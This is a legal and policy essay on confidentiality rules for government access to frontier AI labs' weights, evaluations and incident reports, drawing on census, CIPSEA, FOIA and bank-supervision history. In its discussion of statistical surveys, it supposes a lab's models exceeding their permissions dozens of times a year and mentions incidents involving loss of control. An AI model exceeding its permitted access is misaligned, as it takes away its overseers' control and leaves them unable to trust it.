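# Government access to frontier AI labs: confidentiality rules from official statistics and bank supervision

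## What governments ask frontier labs to show, and how secrets could escape

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Governments want to examine those models, the tests run on them and the accidents they cause, because a capable model can help an attacker and its developer knows far more about it than officials do. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, does most of this work, testing models by agreement with the labs. The labs fear that what they show officials will reach a competitor, a foreign intelligence service, a plaintiff's lawyer or another part of the government. Statistical agencies and bank supervisors have dealt with the same fear for more than a century, and their confidentiality rules offer the longest record to learn from.

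### Weights, evaluations and incident reports

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An official who holds them can question the model as often as necessary, train away its refusals and study its internal workings. Officials can do some of this without a copy of the weights. Labs frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

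Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole product without paying for the research or training. The weights' commercial value falls as rivals catch up, probably within a year or two. The danger lasts longer, because the lab can patch or withdraw the model on its own servers but not a stolen copy. The worst theft would be of a version with its safeguards turned off.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, together with its results. The scores show officials whether the model can, for example, find and exploit software flaws, and show competitors how far ahead the lab is. They lose most of their value to competitors once the lab releases the model and anyone can test it. Transcripts are more dangerous. If testers got the model to write working instructions for an attack, the transcript contains those instructions and the wording that got past the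 safeguards. The wording stops working once the lab fixes the weakness. NIST reports that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made. The attack instructions, however, may remain usable indefinitely. The agency has its own reason to guard the test questions and methods, because a developer who obtains the questions can train a model to pass, which makes the test useless.

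An incident report is a developer's notice to government that a model caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or a loss of control. California already requires such reports from large developers. From one report, an official can learn what failed and what the lab did about it. By comparing reports from several labs, officials can see whether the same thing keeps failing. Attackers would search the reports for unrepaired weaknesses, rivals for material to use in sales pitches, and injured people's lawyers for evidence. Because a lawsuit can continue for years after the repair, a report often keeps its legal value longer than its technical value.

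### Five ways out

Once an agency holds any of this material, it can escape in five ways:

1. The agency lawfully passes it to another agency. Evaluators from across government may already take part in CAISI's tests, and a file that one office opened to measure risk could end up with a prosecutor, a procurement officer or a competition authority who wants it for something else.
2. A court orders the agency to produce it, usually because a party to a lawsuit has asked.
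3. Someone requests it under a public records law, and the agency either has no legal ground to refuse or chooses not to use one. The person asking may be a journalist, but may equally be a competitor.
4. An insider leaks it, for money, out of conviction or through carelessness.
5. An outsider hacks the agency. An agency that tests several labs' models is in one respect a richer target than any of the labs, because it holds secrets from all of them.

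Transfers, court orders and records requests can follow one another for more than a decade, as they did with a monitor's report on the bank HSBC. In 2012 HSBC accepted responsibility for failures in its controls against money laundering and for handling transactions on behalf of sanctioned entities. It avoided prosecution by agreeing, among other things, to let an independent monitor inspect it. Under the monitor's agreement, his reports would go to the bank, the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and a British regulator, and would otherwise stay private unless the department decided that its duties called for disclosure or the law required it. He delivered a report of more than a thousand pages in January 2015. That spring the department described some of the monitor's findings in a public court filing, including that senior managers had pushed back against critical audits.

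The judge overseeing the settlement then ordered the department to file the full report with the court, and in 2016 he ordered its release with redactions. An appeals court reversed the release order the next year but noted that the public could still try a records request. The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed made one in 2019. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2026) that the department could withhold the entire report.

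The ruling also bears on how long a secret stays sensitive. The department argued that criminals could still exploit an old report, because other banks had probably not fixed the same weaknesses. The judge thought this was reasonable but that a few more redactions would solve the problem. He was less persuaded that failings from 2015 would still shake public confidence in HSBC, since the department had not explained why that risk remained a decade later. Labs that build similar systems could make the first argument about a flaw in an AI model, but the second would probably be no more persuasive coming from them.

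### What the law protects by default

A lab with no special statute or written promise still has some protection, starting with trade secret law. In the federal text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. The owner can also sue. These provisions cover hackers and officials who sell what they know. An official who leaks on principle may fall outside the ten-year offense, which requires an intent to convert the secret to someone else's economic benefit. The law also gives a lab little protection against the agency itself, because it exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. It protects employees who tell an official, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law, so a lab cannot use it to keep a whistleblower from going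 to the government.

Under the *Trade Secrets Act* (18 U.S.C. § 1905), a federal employee who discloses a firm's processes, operations, style of work or financial figures without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Model weights and test transcripts plausibly fit that description. But the Act covers only federal officials and a few named groups, such as private-sector employees on formal assignment to an agency. It does not mention state officials, foreign partners or contractors in general. It also punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law", which leaves room for lawful transfers and court orders. Prosecutors seldom use it. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, by TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026. The low number could mean that few officials leak or that few are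 caught.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to, as the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, pointed out in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995). Since 2016, for most exemptions, an agency must also show either that it reasonably foresees harm from release or that a law prohibits release. Exemptions 3, 4 and 8 matter most here.

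#### Exemption 3: another statute forbids release

Exemption 3 is the firmest ground for refusal, because Congress has already made the decision. The statute that protects the information must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding or set out particular criteria or types of material to withhold, according to the Department of Justice's FOIA guide for agencies. If Congress passed the statute after October 28, 2009, it must also expressly cite Exemption 3. In 2015 a federal court refused to let an agency rely on a 2014 information security law that lacked the citation, and a new secrecy clause for AI could fail in the same way. State secrecy laws generally do not qualify.

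The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c), which may already help some frontier labs. It protects confidential business information that the government obtains under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. It also lets the federal laboratory withhold comparable results of its own for up to five years.

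CAISI has used this form of contract, for instance with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). But Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that a spokesperson described the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as updated memoranda of understanding. The labs cannot count on the research statute's protection unless those memoranda meet its terms.

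#### Exemption 4: confidential business information

Without such a statute, a lab relies on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person" (a term that includes companies). The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked for each grocery store's annual food stamp revenue. Lower courts had long required proof that release would cause "substantial competitive harm", and the trial judge ordered release because she found some harm but not enough. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

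The Court did not decide what happens when the government makes no promise of confidentiality. According to the Department of Justice's guide, judges in Washington, D.C., have treated a missing promise as one factor among several, while other judges have assumed that the law requires one. When an agency has said that it will publish information, courts have found that the information is no longer confidential. A lab would be unwise to hand over a model without an express promise.

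The 2016 amendment has also partly brought back the harm question. Some courts, including the federal appeals court in New York, require foreseeable harm to the firm's commercial interests, but a court in California has held that the loss of secrecy is itself sufficient harm.

The words "obtained from a person" are hard to apply to AI testing. In 1969 a court found that the results of Veterans Administration tests on hearing aids had not been obtained from a person, because government staff had done the testing with government equipment, even though the hearing aids had come from outside. A lab that lends a model to CAISI is in much the same position as the hearing-aid makers. Other decisions help the labs. In 2004, for example, an appeals court protected federal inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins. A test transcript is largely the model's own output,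 so it seems closer to the raisin notes, while CAISI's analysis of the transcript seems closer to the hearing-aid data. It is hard to say how a court would divide a document that mixed the two.

Parts of an incident report may not count as protected "commercial" information. In 1998 a court held that records of medical emergencies on airliners were not commercial, because the emergencies did not arise naturally from running flights. Another court has held that damage to a firm's reputation is not a commercial harm. An account of how a model's safeguards work would probably be protected, but a description of what happened to a user might not be.

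Another weakness is that the Trade Secrets Act may no longer cover everything within Exemption 4. Before 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington read the Act as doing so, which meant agencies had to withhold information that FOIA only allowed them to withhold. The department's guide acknowledges that *Argus Leader* widened the exemption and may have changed this. If so, an agency could choose to release some business information that FOIA would let it withhold.

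#### Exemption 8: bank examination

FOIA Exemption 8 would suit the labs best if it applied to them. It protects anything contained in or related to examination reports prepared by or for an agency that supervises financial institutions, and the Department of Justice notes that courts read it very broadly. They have extended "financial institutions" to include investment advisers and debt collectors. But one court defined the term as an entity that manages money, credit or capital, which still leaves out an AI developer.

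Even when an exemption covers bank supervision records, the agency must show that releasing them would cause harm. In the HSBC dispute, nobody contested that Exemption 8 covered the whole report, but in 2024 an appeals court sent the case back because the Justice Department had not shown harm from releasing each part. When the case returned, the only concern that justified withholding the whole report was that foreign regulators would stop trusting American monitors with confidential material. CAISI, which works with the British institute, could one day need the same argument, but it would have to rely on a different exemption.

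### Two older bargains

A statistical agency such as the Census Bureau may not use what it learns against the firm that supplied it. Before a firm answers, the agency gives a confidentiality pledge, which states who will see the answers and for what use. The use must be statistical, which means describing groups and never deciding anything about one respondent. If a company's answers suggest that it has broken the law, the Bureau can neither act on them nor alert an agency that could. Congress has written these protections into statute, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Census Act's secrecy rules qualify under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. An official who discovered a dangerous model under a purely statistical pledge could therefore count it in a total but could not order the lab to hold it back.

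A bank supervisor, by contrast, may use what it learns against the bank. Its examiners read internal files and write frank assessments, and it can order the bank to change its practices or punish it. In exchange, the supervisor keeps the results from nearly everyone else. Courts have found two reasons for this in the history of Exemption 8: publishing a candid report might start a run on a bank, and banks would cooperate less if competitors could read their examinations. The protection has even covered records of banks that had already closed. But the criminal statute on bank examiners' disclosures makes exceptions for court orders and for Congress. And when a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general must write a report on it. The agency must release that report on request, and it can't use Exemption 8 to withhold any information about the bank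 except its customers' identities.

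## Deciding what the state may use the information for

The confidentiality rules for official statistics restrict officials more than those for bank supervision, because officials' permitted uses of a firm's answer are settled before they see it. An agency cannot later use the answer against the firm, even for a good reason, unless the firm consents or Congress changes the law. That restriction suits some of the information frontier labs hold but would be a mistake for the rest.

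### The pledge and the law behind it

Before a federal agency runs a survey, it must publish a notice and allow 60 days for comment. It then publishes a second notice and allows 30 more days while the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal surveys, considers the plan. When the survey goes out, the agency tells each firm why it wants the information, how it will use it and how far it will keep it confidential. OMB's guidance in the Federal Register (2007) includes a model pledge in which the agency promises to use the answers "for statistical purposes only" and to show them in identifiable form only to its employees or agents, who face a fine or jail if they willfully disclose them.

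The Census Bureau's pledge rests on section 9(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 13*, which forbids officials to do three things:

1. Use the information for "any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied".
2. Publish anything from which a reader could identify the data of a particular establishment or individual.
3. Let anyone except "sworn officers and employees" examine the individual reports.

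Congress later extended the protection to the copies that firms keep in their own files. Section 8 also prohibits using tabulations or copies of reports that the Bureau supplies to others "to the detriment of any respondent", except to prosecute violations of the census law.

Many other agencies had weaker protection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for instance, had to rely on policy statements, court precedents or custom, according to the National Academies' *Protection of the Confidentiality of Data Providers' Information*. Congress changed that with the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) of 2002, which it re-enacted in 2019. The act makes any federal agency's pledge legally binding if the agency promises both to keep the information confidential and to use it only for statistical purposes.

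CIPSEA's definitions, now in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, separate permitted statistical purposes from forbidden nonstatistical ones. A statistical purpose is "the description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups" without identifying the people or organizations in them. It includes developing methods for such work. A nonstatistical purpose is any other use of data that could identify a respondent, including regulation, law enforcement, deciding legal cases, and anything else that changes what a particular firm or person is entitled to. Releasing the data in answer to a public records request is also nonstatistical. An agency may therefore study whether frontier labs as a group are spending more on security, but it may not use one lab's answer to decide whether that lab is spending enough.

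The U.S. Code lets an agency disclose identifiable answers for another use if the respondent gives informed consent and the head of the agency approves. The agency can also disclose a respondent's false answers to law enforcement without consent, so the pledge does not protect a lab that lies on a survey.

A statistical agency must "clearly distinguish" any data it collects for nonstatistical purposes and notify the public "before the data or information is collected". OMB also controls how such agencies word their weaker promises. One of its sample statements avoids the word "confidential" and offers only the protection of the FOIA exemptions and the Trade Secrets Act, which is roughly what a lab gets by default. If an agency promises both confidentiality and exclusively statistical use, CIPSEA binds it even if it never names the act. A lab's lawyers should therefore look for the promise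 about use, because an agency can keep a lab's information secret from everyone else and still use it to regulate the lab.

### Where the rule came from

The US census protected business answers before personal ones. From 1790 to 1840, census takers posted the population returns in public places so that neighbors could spot mistakes. Few people seem to have minded, according to the sociologist Robert C. Davis's history of census confidentiality. But when Congress added questions about manufacturing in 1810, firms resisted them, and the results were poor. In 1820 the government made such answers voluntary. In 1840 it told census takers to treat them as "strictly confidential", yet several counties in Virginia, Georgia, Alabama and Louisiana refused to answer, and a southern journal asked whether the questions were a first step toward direct taxes. In 1880 Congress set a fine of up to $500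 for any census taker who disclosed statistics of property or business.

By then firms also had reason to fear other officials, because Congress was starting to regulate railroad rates and investigate monopolies. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace the modern pledge to statisticians of this period, such as Carroll Wright, the first head of the federal Department of Labor. Leading statisticians argued that firms would answer fully and truthfully only if nobody could force a statistical agency to share the answers with regulators, tax collectors, congressional investigators or competitors.

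The two kinds of work came into conflict after 1903, when the Census Bureau moved into the new Department of Commerce and Labor. The Bureau of Corporations, in the same department, investigated large companies during President Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts, and it wanted to see individual manufacturers' census returns. The secretary in charge of both bureaus ordered the census director to open the returns, but the director refused because his staff had gathered them under a pledge of secrecy. The dispute went to the cabinet, which decided that the government should not use the returns in that way. This account comes from the statistician Walter Willcox, who gave it in 1914 and said he might be misremembering.

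Congress then wrote the principle into the 1909 law for the next census. Officials could use what a manufacturer reported "only for the statistical purposes for which it is supplied", could not publish anything that identified an establishment, and could let only sworn employees see the returns. Section 9(a) repeats these rules almost word for word. In a 1910 proclamation, President William Howard Taft promised the wider public that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army service or law enforcement, and that nobody could "be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required".

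The 1909 clause covered business returns but not household ones, so households had only Taft's proclamation to protect them. During World War I, officials used individuals' census answers to find and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, arguing that the proclamation lacked the force of law. Congress extended the statutory protection to households in 1929. A lab that relies on a press release or an official's assurance when it shows CAISI sensitive material is in the same position that households were in before 1929.

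The pledge's effect on the answers is harder to establish. Davis thought nobody could measure it precisely, though the pledge seemed to be one reason the census was able to grow. The National Academies treat a credible pledge as essential to high response rates and accurate answers. The case for a pledge is strongest where officials cannot check the answers themselves. An agency that could audit every lab's computers would gain little from one, but an agency that wants to know how many near misses a lab has not disclosed depends on the lab's candor.

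### Lawsuits and records requests

In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), available on FindLaw, the Supreme Court decided whether the census confidentiality pledge, which kept out other officials, also held against a court order. The 1980 census had found that Essex County, New Jersey, and Denver, Colorado, were losing population. Both governments believed that the Bureau had wrongly recorded occupied homes as vacant, and they wanted its address lists to check. The county sued under FOIA, while Denver sought the lists through discovery, the procedure by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other.

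These requests were about as harmless as such requests can be. The local officials wanted the lists only to correct the count, which is a statistical purpose. The trial judge in Denver's case had ordered the Bureau to remove names, and city employees who saw the lists would have had to take an oath of secrecy. One appeals court ordered the Bureau to disclose the information to the county, but another denied Denver's request.

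The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Bureau in both cases. It held that the Census Act's secrecy rules met FOIA's Exemption 3 and also created a privilege against discovery, which applied "despite the need demonstrated by the litigant". Removing the names made no difference, because Congress had protected the data as well as the respondents' identities. The county's statistical aim did not help it either, because only sworn census employees may handle the data. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that people who had answered in confidence would not care why the Bureau had disclosed what they told it.

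Congress can end this protection at any time by authorizing disclosure. *Baldrige* also concerned lists of homes, although section 9(a) of the Census Act protects establishments in the same words as individuals. A lab that answered another agency under CIPSEA would have a good but not certain argument from *Baldrige* against disclosure. OMB treats CIPSEA as a FOIA Exemption 3 statute, and the act's ban on adjudicatory uses suggests a privilege in lawsuits. But courts read such privileges strictly, and the Supreme Court based *Baldrige* on the wording and history of the Census Act.

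### Which AI material fits

Under a statistical pledge, the government cannot use a truthful answer to block a release, fine a lab or prosecute anyone. Such a pledge is therefore suitable for an agency that wants to measure the industry, but not for one that must act against a single firm. Before collecting anything, the agency should ask whether an official who read one lab's answer might need to take action against that lab.

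Total training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training models, passes this test. Officials want to know how fast it is growing, and they can learn that without taking action against anyone. But the industry is so small that even a total can reveal a lab's figure. Suppose three labs reported their compute and an agency published a total of 10 units. A lab that had used 6 would know that its two rivals had together used 4, and if one rival was plainly small, it could closely estimate the other's figure. CIPSEA treats data as identifiable if a reader could reasonably infer the respondent "by either direct or indirect means", so the agency might have to publish something vaguer, such as a growth rate.

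The same figure would fail the test if a law applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. An enforcer would need to know whether a particular lab had exceeded that amount, and would have to ask for the figure separately, without a statistical pledge.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, may soon face this problem. EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys asking 196 companies that run data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C., about their electricity use and servers. In April 2026 EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the agency planned to develop a mandatory national survey. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), which reported on an earlier pilot with 50 buildings, concluded that valid estimates would need industry cooperation.

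But the senators who asked for the mandatory survey want it for more than statistics. In March 2026 seven technology companies had promised the administration that they would pay for the new power their data centers need. Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2026) called the survey necessary to hold data center companies accountable, including for their commitments on utility costs. If EIA collected the answers under a statistical pledge, it could publish how much power the data centers in a state use, but it could not tell the senators which company had broken its promise. Abbey's letter did not specify which confidentiality rules would apply, so EIA will have to choose them before it sends out the forms.

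A statistical pledge also suits counts of incidents by type, at least for minor failures and near misses. A lab might admit on a statistical form that its models had exceeded their permissions 40 times in a year, which it would never volunteer to a regulator. The pledge does not suit individual reports of serious incidents, because someone may have to use them to warn other labs, demand a repair or open an investigation. Officials can still count those incidents. In 1977 a presidential commission on federal paperwork recommended that agencies never use statistical information for regulation, but make regulatory information available for statistics under safeguards. On that principle, an AI regulator could pass its incident reports to statisticians for counting, and the statisticians could send back only totals.

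A statistical pledge is unsuitable for a dangerous-capability result on one unreleased model. If testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, somebody needs to be able to delay its release. Under the pledge, the testers could only count the result and use it to improve their tests, unless the lab consented, and the labs with the worst results would have the most to lose by consenting. The pledge might restrict CAISI little today, because CAISI tests by agreement. It would matter more if Congress later created a regulator with the power to stop a release, because the regulator could not use the old results without the labs' consent.

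A copy of the weights is an even worse fit for statistical use. An agency cannot add several labs' weights into a useful total, and whatever an official learns by running a model concerns one lab's product. An agency could perhaps hold weights purely to develop testing methods, which might satisfy CIPSEA's definition of a statistical purpose. But the confidentiality pledge would do little to prevent theft, the lab's main fear, because it does not bind the foreign intelligence services most likely to want the weights.

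### One agency with two arms

Governments will want both industry-wide figures and the power to act on one lab, so one option is to put a statistical arm and a supervisory arm inside the same agency. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service audits taxpayers and also contains a recognized statistical division. The Federal Reserve Board supervises banks and also contains a recognized statistical unit, the Microeconomic Surveys Unit, which OMB recognized shortly before issuing the 2007 guidance.

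Under that guidance, a unit's head applies to the government's chief statistician with the parent agency's agreement, and must show that the unit's work is predominantly statistical. Much depends on OMB's judgment because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System*, the law does not explicitly define the steps OMB must take to designate a principal statistical agency. Once a unit is recognized, its parent agency has a legal duty to support its work, and the unit can bring in contractors and outside researchers under the same obligations as its staff. CAISI is not recognized, so it could offer a CIPSEA pledge today only if its own employees collected the answers directly from the labs. Alternatively, it could ask a recognized agency to run the survey. Two of them, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, are in the same department as CAISI.

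The separation has to extend to computers. Federal departments have been consolidating their data processing to save money and improve security. The National Academies advise a statistical agency to work with its department on arrangements that leave the agency in control of data it has pledged to keep confidential. Staff are harder to separate. Few officials can interpret a frontier lab's answers, and the same expert might be useful in both the statistical and inspection arms. But an inspector who has read a lab's statistical return cannot forget it, and the lab could never be sure whether the return had prompted the inspector's next visit. The two arms would need separate staff, and perhaps a waiting period before anyone moved from statistics to inspection. This would be expensive because experts are scarce, and labs would have to answer some questions twice.

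Moving the two arms into separate agencies would not help much if one official could still give orders to both. By Willcox's account, the census director who refused his secretary's order prevailed only because the cabinet backed him. A statute that also binds the secretary, as section 9(a) now does, is a better safeguard than a director's willingness to refuse.

### When officials learn of a danger

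Many people will find the statistical pledge intolerable when the danger is grave. If a lab revealed on a statistical form that thieves had copied its most capable model, a government that knew this and did nothing would be hard to defend.

OMB has dealt with a similar conflict in surveys where interviewers may come across child abuse that some laws oblige them to report to the authorities. It lets agencies run these surveys under CIPSEA if they warn respondents of this duty at the outset and the respondents consent. An AI survey could carry the same kind of warning about stolen weights or an imminent threat to life, although Congress would probably first have to pass a law requiring the report. But a lab that has read the warning can leave out the answers it covers.

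Congress could instead create an exception later. It did this in 2001, when section 508 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the attorney general ask a court for identifiable records held by the National Center for Education Statistics if they were relevant to a terrorism case. When the National Academies reviewed this provision, nobody had used it or tested its effect on response rates, but they thought its existence was unhelpful to trust. A similar exception would probably damage trust more among frontier labs, because their lawyers would notice it at once, while most people who fill in an education survey will never hear of section 508.

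The pledge forbids action against the lab that answered, but the government may still act on the problem that the answers reveal. If a survey showed that thieves had taken model weights from several labs, the government could warn the whole industry or write a security rule for all labs. A supervisor could also use its own powers to inspect every lab and find the thefts without the statisticians' help. These steps take time, however, and a stolen model may already be in use.

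The objection is therefore right about emergencies, but the government can meet it by keeping them off the statistical form, without weakening the confidentiality pledge. Labs should report thefts, losses of control and dangerous test results to an official who has the power to respond. The statistical form should include a question only if the government could accept taking no action on the worst possible answer.

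## Keeping the information from other agencies and the courts

In the forty years before the Supreme Court decided *Baldrige*, other parts of the government found ways around the census confidentiality pledge and the weaker promises of other agencies. Congress suspended the pledge during World War II. Antitrust lawyers later used a general law on information sharing to get answers that oil companies had given another agency. When the Census Bureau refused to open its files, investigators demanded the copies that firms had kept. Congress has since closed most of these routes for official statistics, but not for information a lab gives CAISI.

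### The wartime suspension

In 1939, before the United States entered World War II, FBI officials proposed an amendment that would have opened individual census returns to the FBI and military intelligence. The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition, and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed to shelve it. After the 1940 election the administration forced Austin to retire, and his successor, J. C. Capt, revived the idea within days of his confirmation. The Senate passed Capt's bill, but it stalled in a House committee. At Capt's suggestion, the administration's allies then added the provision to the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942.

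Section 1402 of that act let the Secretary of Commerce give any record in the department to any agency whose head asked for it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". It applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and covered records the department already held, so firms that had answered under the 1929 secrecy rules lost their protection.

Anderson and Seltzer searched the Commerce Department's files and documented nine cases between August 1942 and November 1945 in which an agency requested business data. In five of them the agency wanted lists of names and addresses. The Treasury, for instance, wanted to send war bond posters to shops. In the other four the agency wanted figures for particular plants, such as the output of certain chemicals. The department granted every request except one from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and fertilizer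 producer, which withdrew its request after the department balked at releasing figures that a trade association had gathered privately.

The real number was probably much higher. Stuart Rice, who oversaw federal statistics at the Bureau of the Budget (OMB's predecessor), complained in August 1942 that agencies were not notifying his office of their requests, though the rules required it. His letters listed at least 31 requests in the 96 days since the rules took effect. At that rate, agencies would have made about 600 requests for business data while the section was in force. Anderson and Seltzer therefore treat nine as a minimum and warn that the record is incomplete. They found none of the relevant papers in the Census Bureau's archives, and once the transfers became routine, agencies often approached census officials directly.

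Firms seem to have accepted the arrangement, and most of the known transfers seem to have been for economic planning or procurement rather than prosecution. But Anderson and Seltzer list no purpose for seven of the nine cases and make no claim about what the recipients did with the data. Congress let the section lapse in March 1947. By 1975 officials had forgotten it so thoroughly that Joseph Duncan, then in charge of federal statistical policy, told a conference he knew of no instance in which government statisticians had breached a confidentiality pledge.

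### A sharing law with a loophole

The Federal Reports Act, which Congress passed in December 1942, outlasted the war. It was meant to spare firms from answering the same question twice, so it let agencies pass information to each other and made the recipient's staff liable to the same penalties as the original collector's. An agency could release a firm's information only if it met one of four conditions:

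1. It released only totals or summaries.
2. Nobody had declared the information confidential when the agency collected it.
3. The firm consented.
4. The receiving agency had its own authority to collect the information, backed by criminal penalties for refusing.

Statisticians understood the last condition to mean that two statistical agencies with the same survey powers could share one questionnaire. The Justice Department thought that its ability to obtain subpoenas was enough to meet the condition. Clem Linnenberg, an analyst at the Budget Bureau, rejected that reading in 1945 because the department could only recommend that a grand jury ask a court for a subpoena. He also concluded that his own bureau could not order the Justice Department to stop asking for information or order another agency to refuse.

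The weakness mattered in 1957, when the Interior Department's Bureau of Mines was collecting oil statistics on a voluntary form. If a company ticked a box withholding permission to disclose its data, the bureau promised to keep the data confidential except from defense agencies. When gasoline prices jumped during the Suez crisis, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for all of the Interior Department's petroleum files. The department refused, but gave way in September after he asked again. The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, protested that the statistics would be worthless if any one of the few large companies that dominated production refused to report. He suggested that prosecutors subpoena the companies instead.

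A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies in May 1958. That November the Budget Bureau gave up trying to block the transfer, and one of its officials, Peyton Stapp, wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". The judge acquitted the companies in 1960 as soon as the prosecution finished presenting its case. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the bureau's data played any part in the trial.

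### The company's own copy

Antitrust investigators could not use the Federal Reports Act to get the Census Bureau's files, because the bureau's own statute protected them. Ed Goldfield, a senior census official, later recalled telling investigators from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to copy the census form and send it out under their own name. They replied that firms would not answer the commission as honestly as they had answered the Census Bureau. The returns were valuable as evidence because the bureau had promised firms confidentiality.

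The investigators then learned that the bureau sent each firm a spare form to fill in and keep. They began to demand these copies, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). The FTC was investigating whether the paper company's acquisitions broke antitrust law, and had ordered it to hand over its file copies along with much other material. St. Regis refused and faced a penalty of $100 a day. The company cited the wording on the census form, which was marked "Confidential" and stated that nobody could use the report "for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation".

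The Solicitor General, who argues for the United States before the Court, defended the FTC's penalties but sided with the Census Bureau and the company against the FTC about the copies. The Court voted six to three to order St. Regis to produce them. Justice Tom Clark wrote that section 9 of the Census Act restricted only the officials who received the reports, and that neither a presidential proclamation nor the words on a form could extend the statute. He reasoned that courts should not suppress evidence unless a law strictly requires it. Congress had shown it could write such a law when it kept railroad and trucking companies' accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The FTC could also have demanded the same facts from the company's ordinary records, so getting the copies only saved work.

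Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He noted that the Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate anyone, so a promise not to use the information for those purposes made sense only if it bound the agencies that do. The government should not escape its word, he wrote, "by picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise". Black's reading was probably closer to what firms had believed when they filled in the forms. But a lab should plan for a judge who reads the law as Clark did, because courts usually interpret secrecy statutes narrowly.

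Witnesses in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962) said the ruling did damage quickly. Richard Scammon, the census director, testified that about 75 percent of large retailers had answered a new monthly survey, compared with the more than 90 percent that had usually cooperated before the ruling. He admitted that he could not isolate the ruling's effect, but said that in one typical week his staff had spoken to seven large companies that were not cooperating, and all seven had brought up the ruling. Some firms destroyed their file copies, so the FTC had nothing to subpoena and the Census Bureau could no longer ask those firms to check an answer against the file.

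The FTC replied that it had asked well over 100 companies for either their census copies or the same information in another form, and that a quick check had found no objections. Neither side's evidence is strong, because Scammon was comparing a new survey with older ones while asking Congress for a new law, and the firms the FTC asked could send the information in another form. The seven conversations are the best sign that the ruling itself changed behavior.

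Congress acted within a year. *Public Law 87-813* (1962) bars other parts of the government from requiring a firm to hand over its own copies of census reports. The copies are "immune from legal process", which also stops private litigants, and nobody may use them as evidence without the firm's consent.

The protection covers the document but not the facts in it, so an investigator can still ask the firm the same question the Census Bureau asked, and the firm must answer. The original bill would have protected "information, reports, and other data", but the Budget Bureau, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department all insisted on the narrower "census reports". A Budget Bureau witness told the committee that even an explanatory sheet attached to the copy would not be protected. Representative Morris Udall saw another possible gap, because courts had been ordering taxpayers to ask the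 tax authorities for replacement copies of their returns, and a judge might do the same with a census report.

### Energy data

The 1962 law did not cover other agencies' surveys. By 1981 the EIA was requiring 27 energy companies to answer 7,200 individual requests for data on almost every aspect of their finances. On request, it gave the answers to other agencies, including the antitrust enforcers at the Justice Department and the FTC. Shell challenged this practice, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Lewis Powell (1981) dissented, warning that enforcers might obtain information this way that the law would bar them from getting directly. A company that receives a subpoena learns what prosecutors want and can contest it in court, but a company may never learn that one agency has sent its file to another.

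A decade later, after oil prices rose in 1989 and 1990, the Justice Department asked the EIA for individual companies' data for a price-fixing investigation. The EIA tried to refuse because it believed that its role as a statistical agency protected the data, and the department at first closed its investigation without them. The department then reconsidered, and in March 1991 it decided that the law required the EIA to give any data it collected, including company secrets, to any federal agency that asked for official purposes. According to Anderson and Seltzer, this policy remained on the EIA's website until 2005.

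CIPSEA remedied this in 2002 by forbidding the EIA to use the disclosure provisions of the energy statutes, which the act lists individually, to release data collected under a pledge of exclusively statistical use. This protection applies only if the EIA makes that pledge. Its forms for surveys outside CIPSEA still warn companies that it must give their data to other federal agencies on request. A data center operator that receives the planned national survey should look for that warning before answering.

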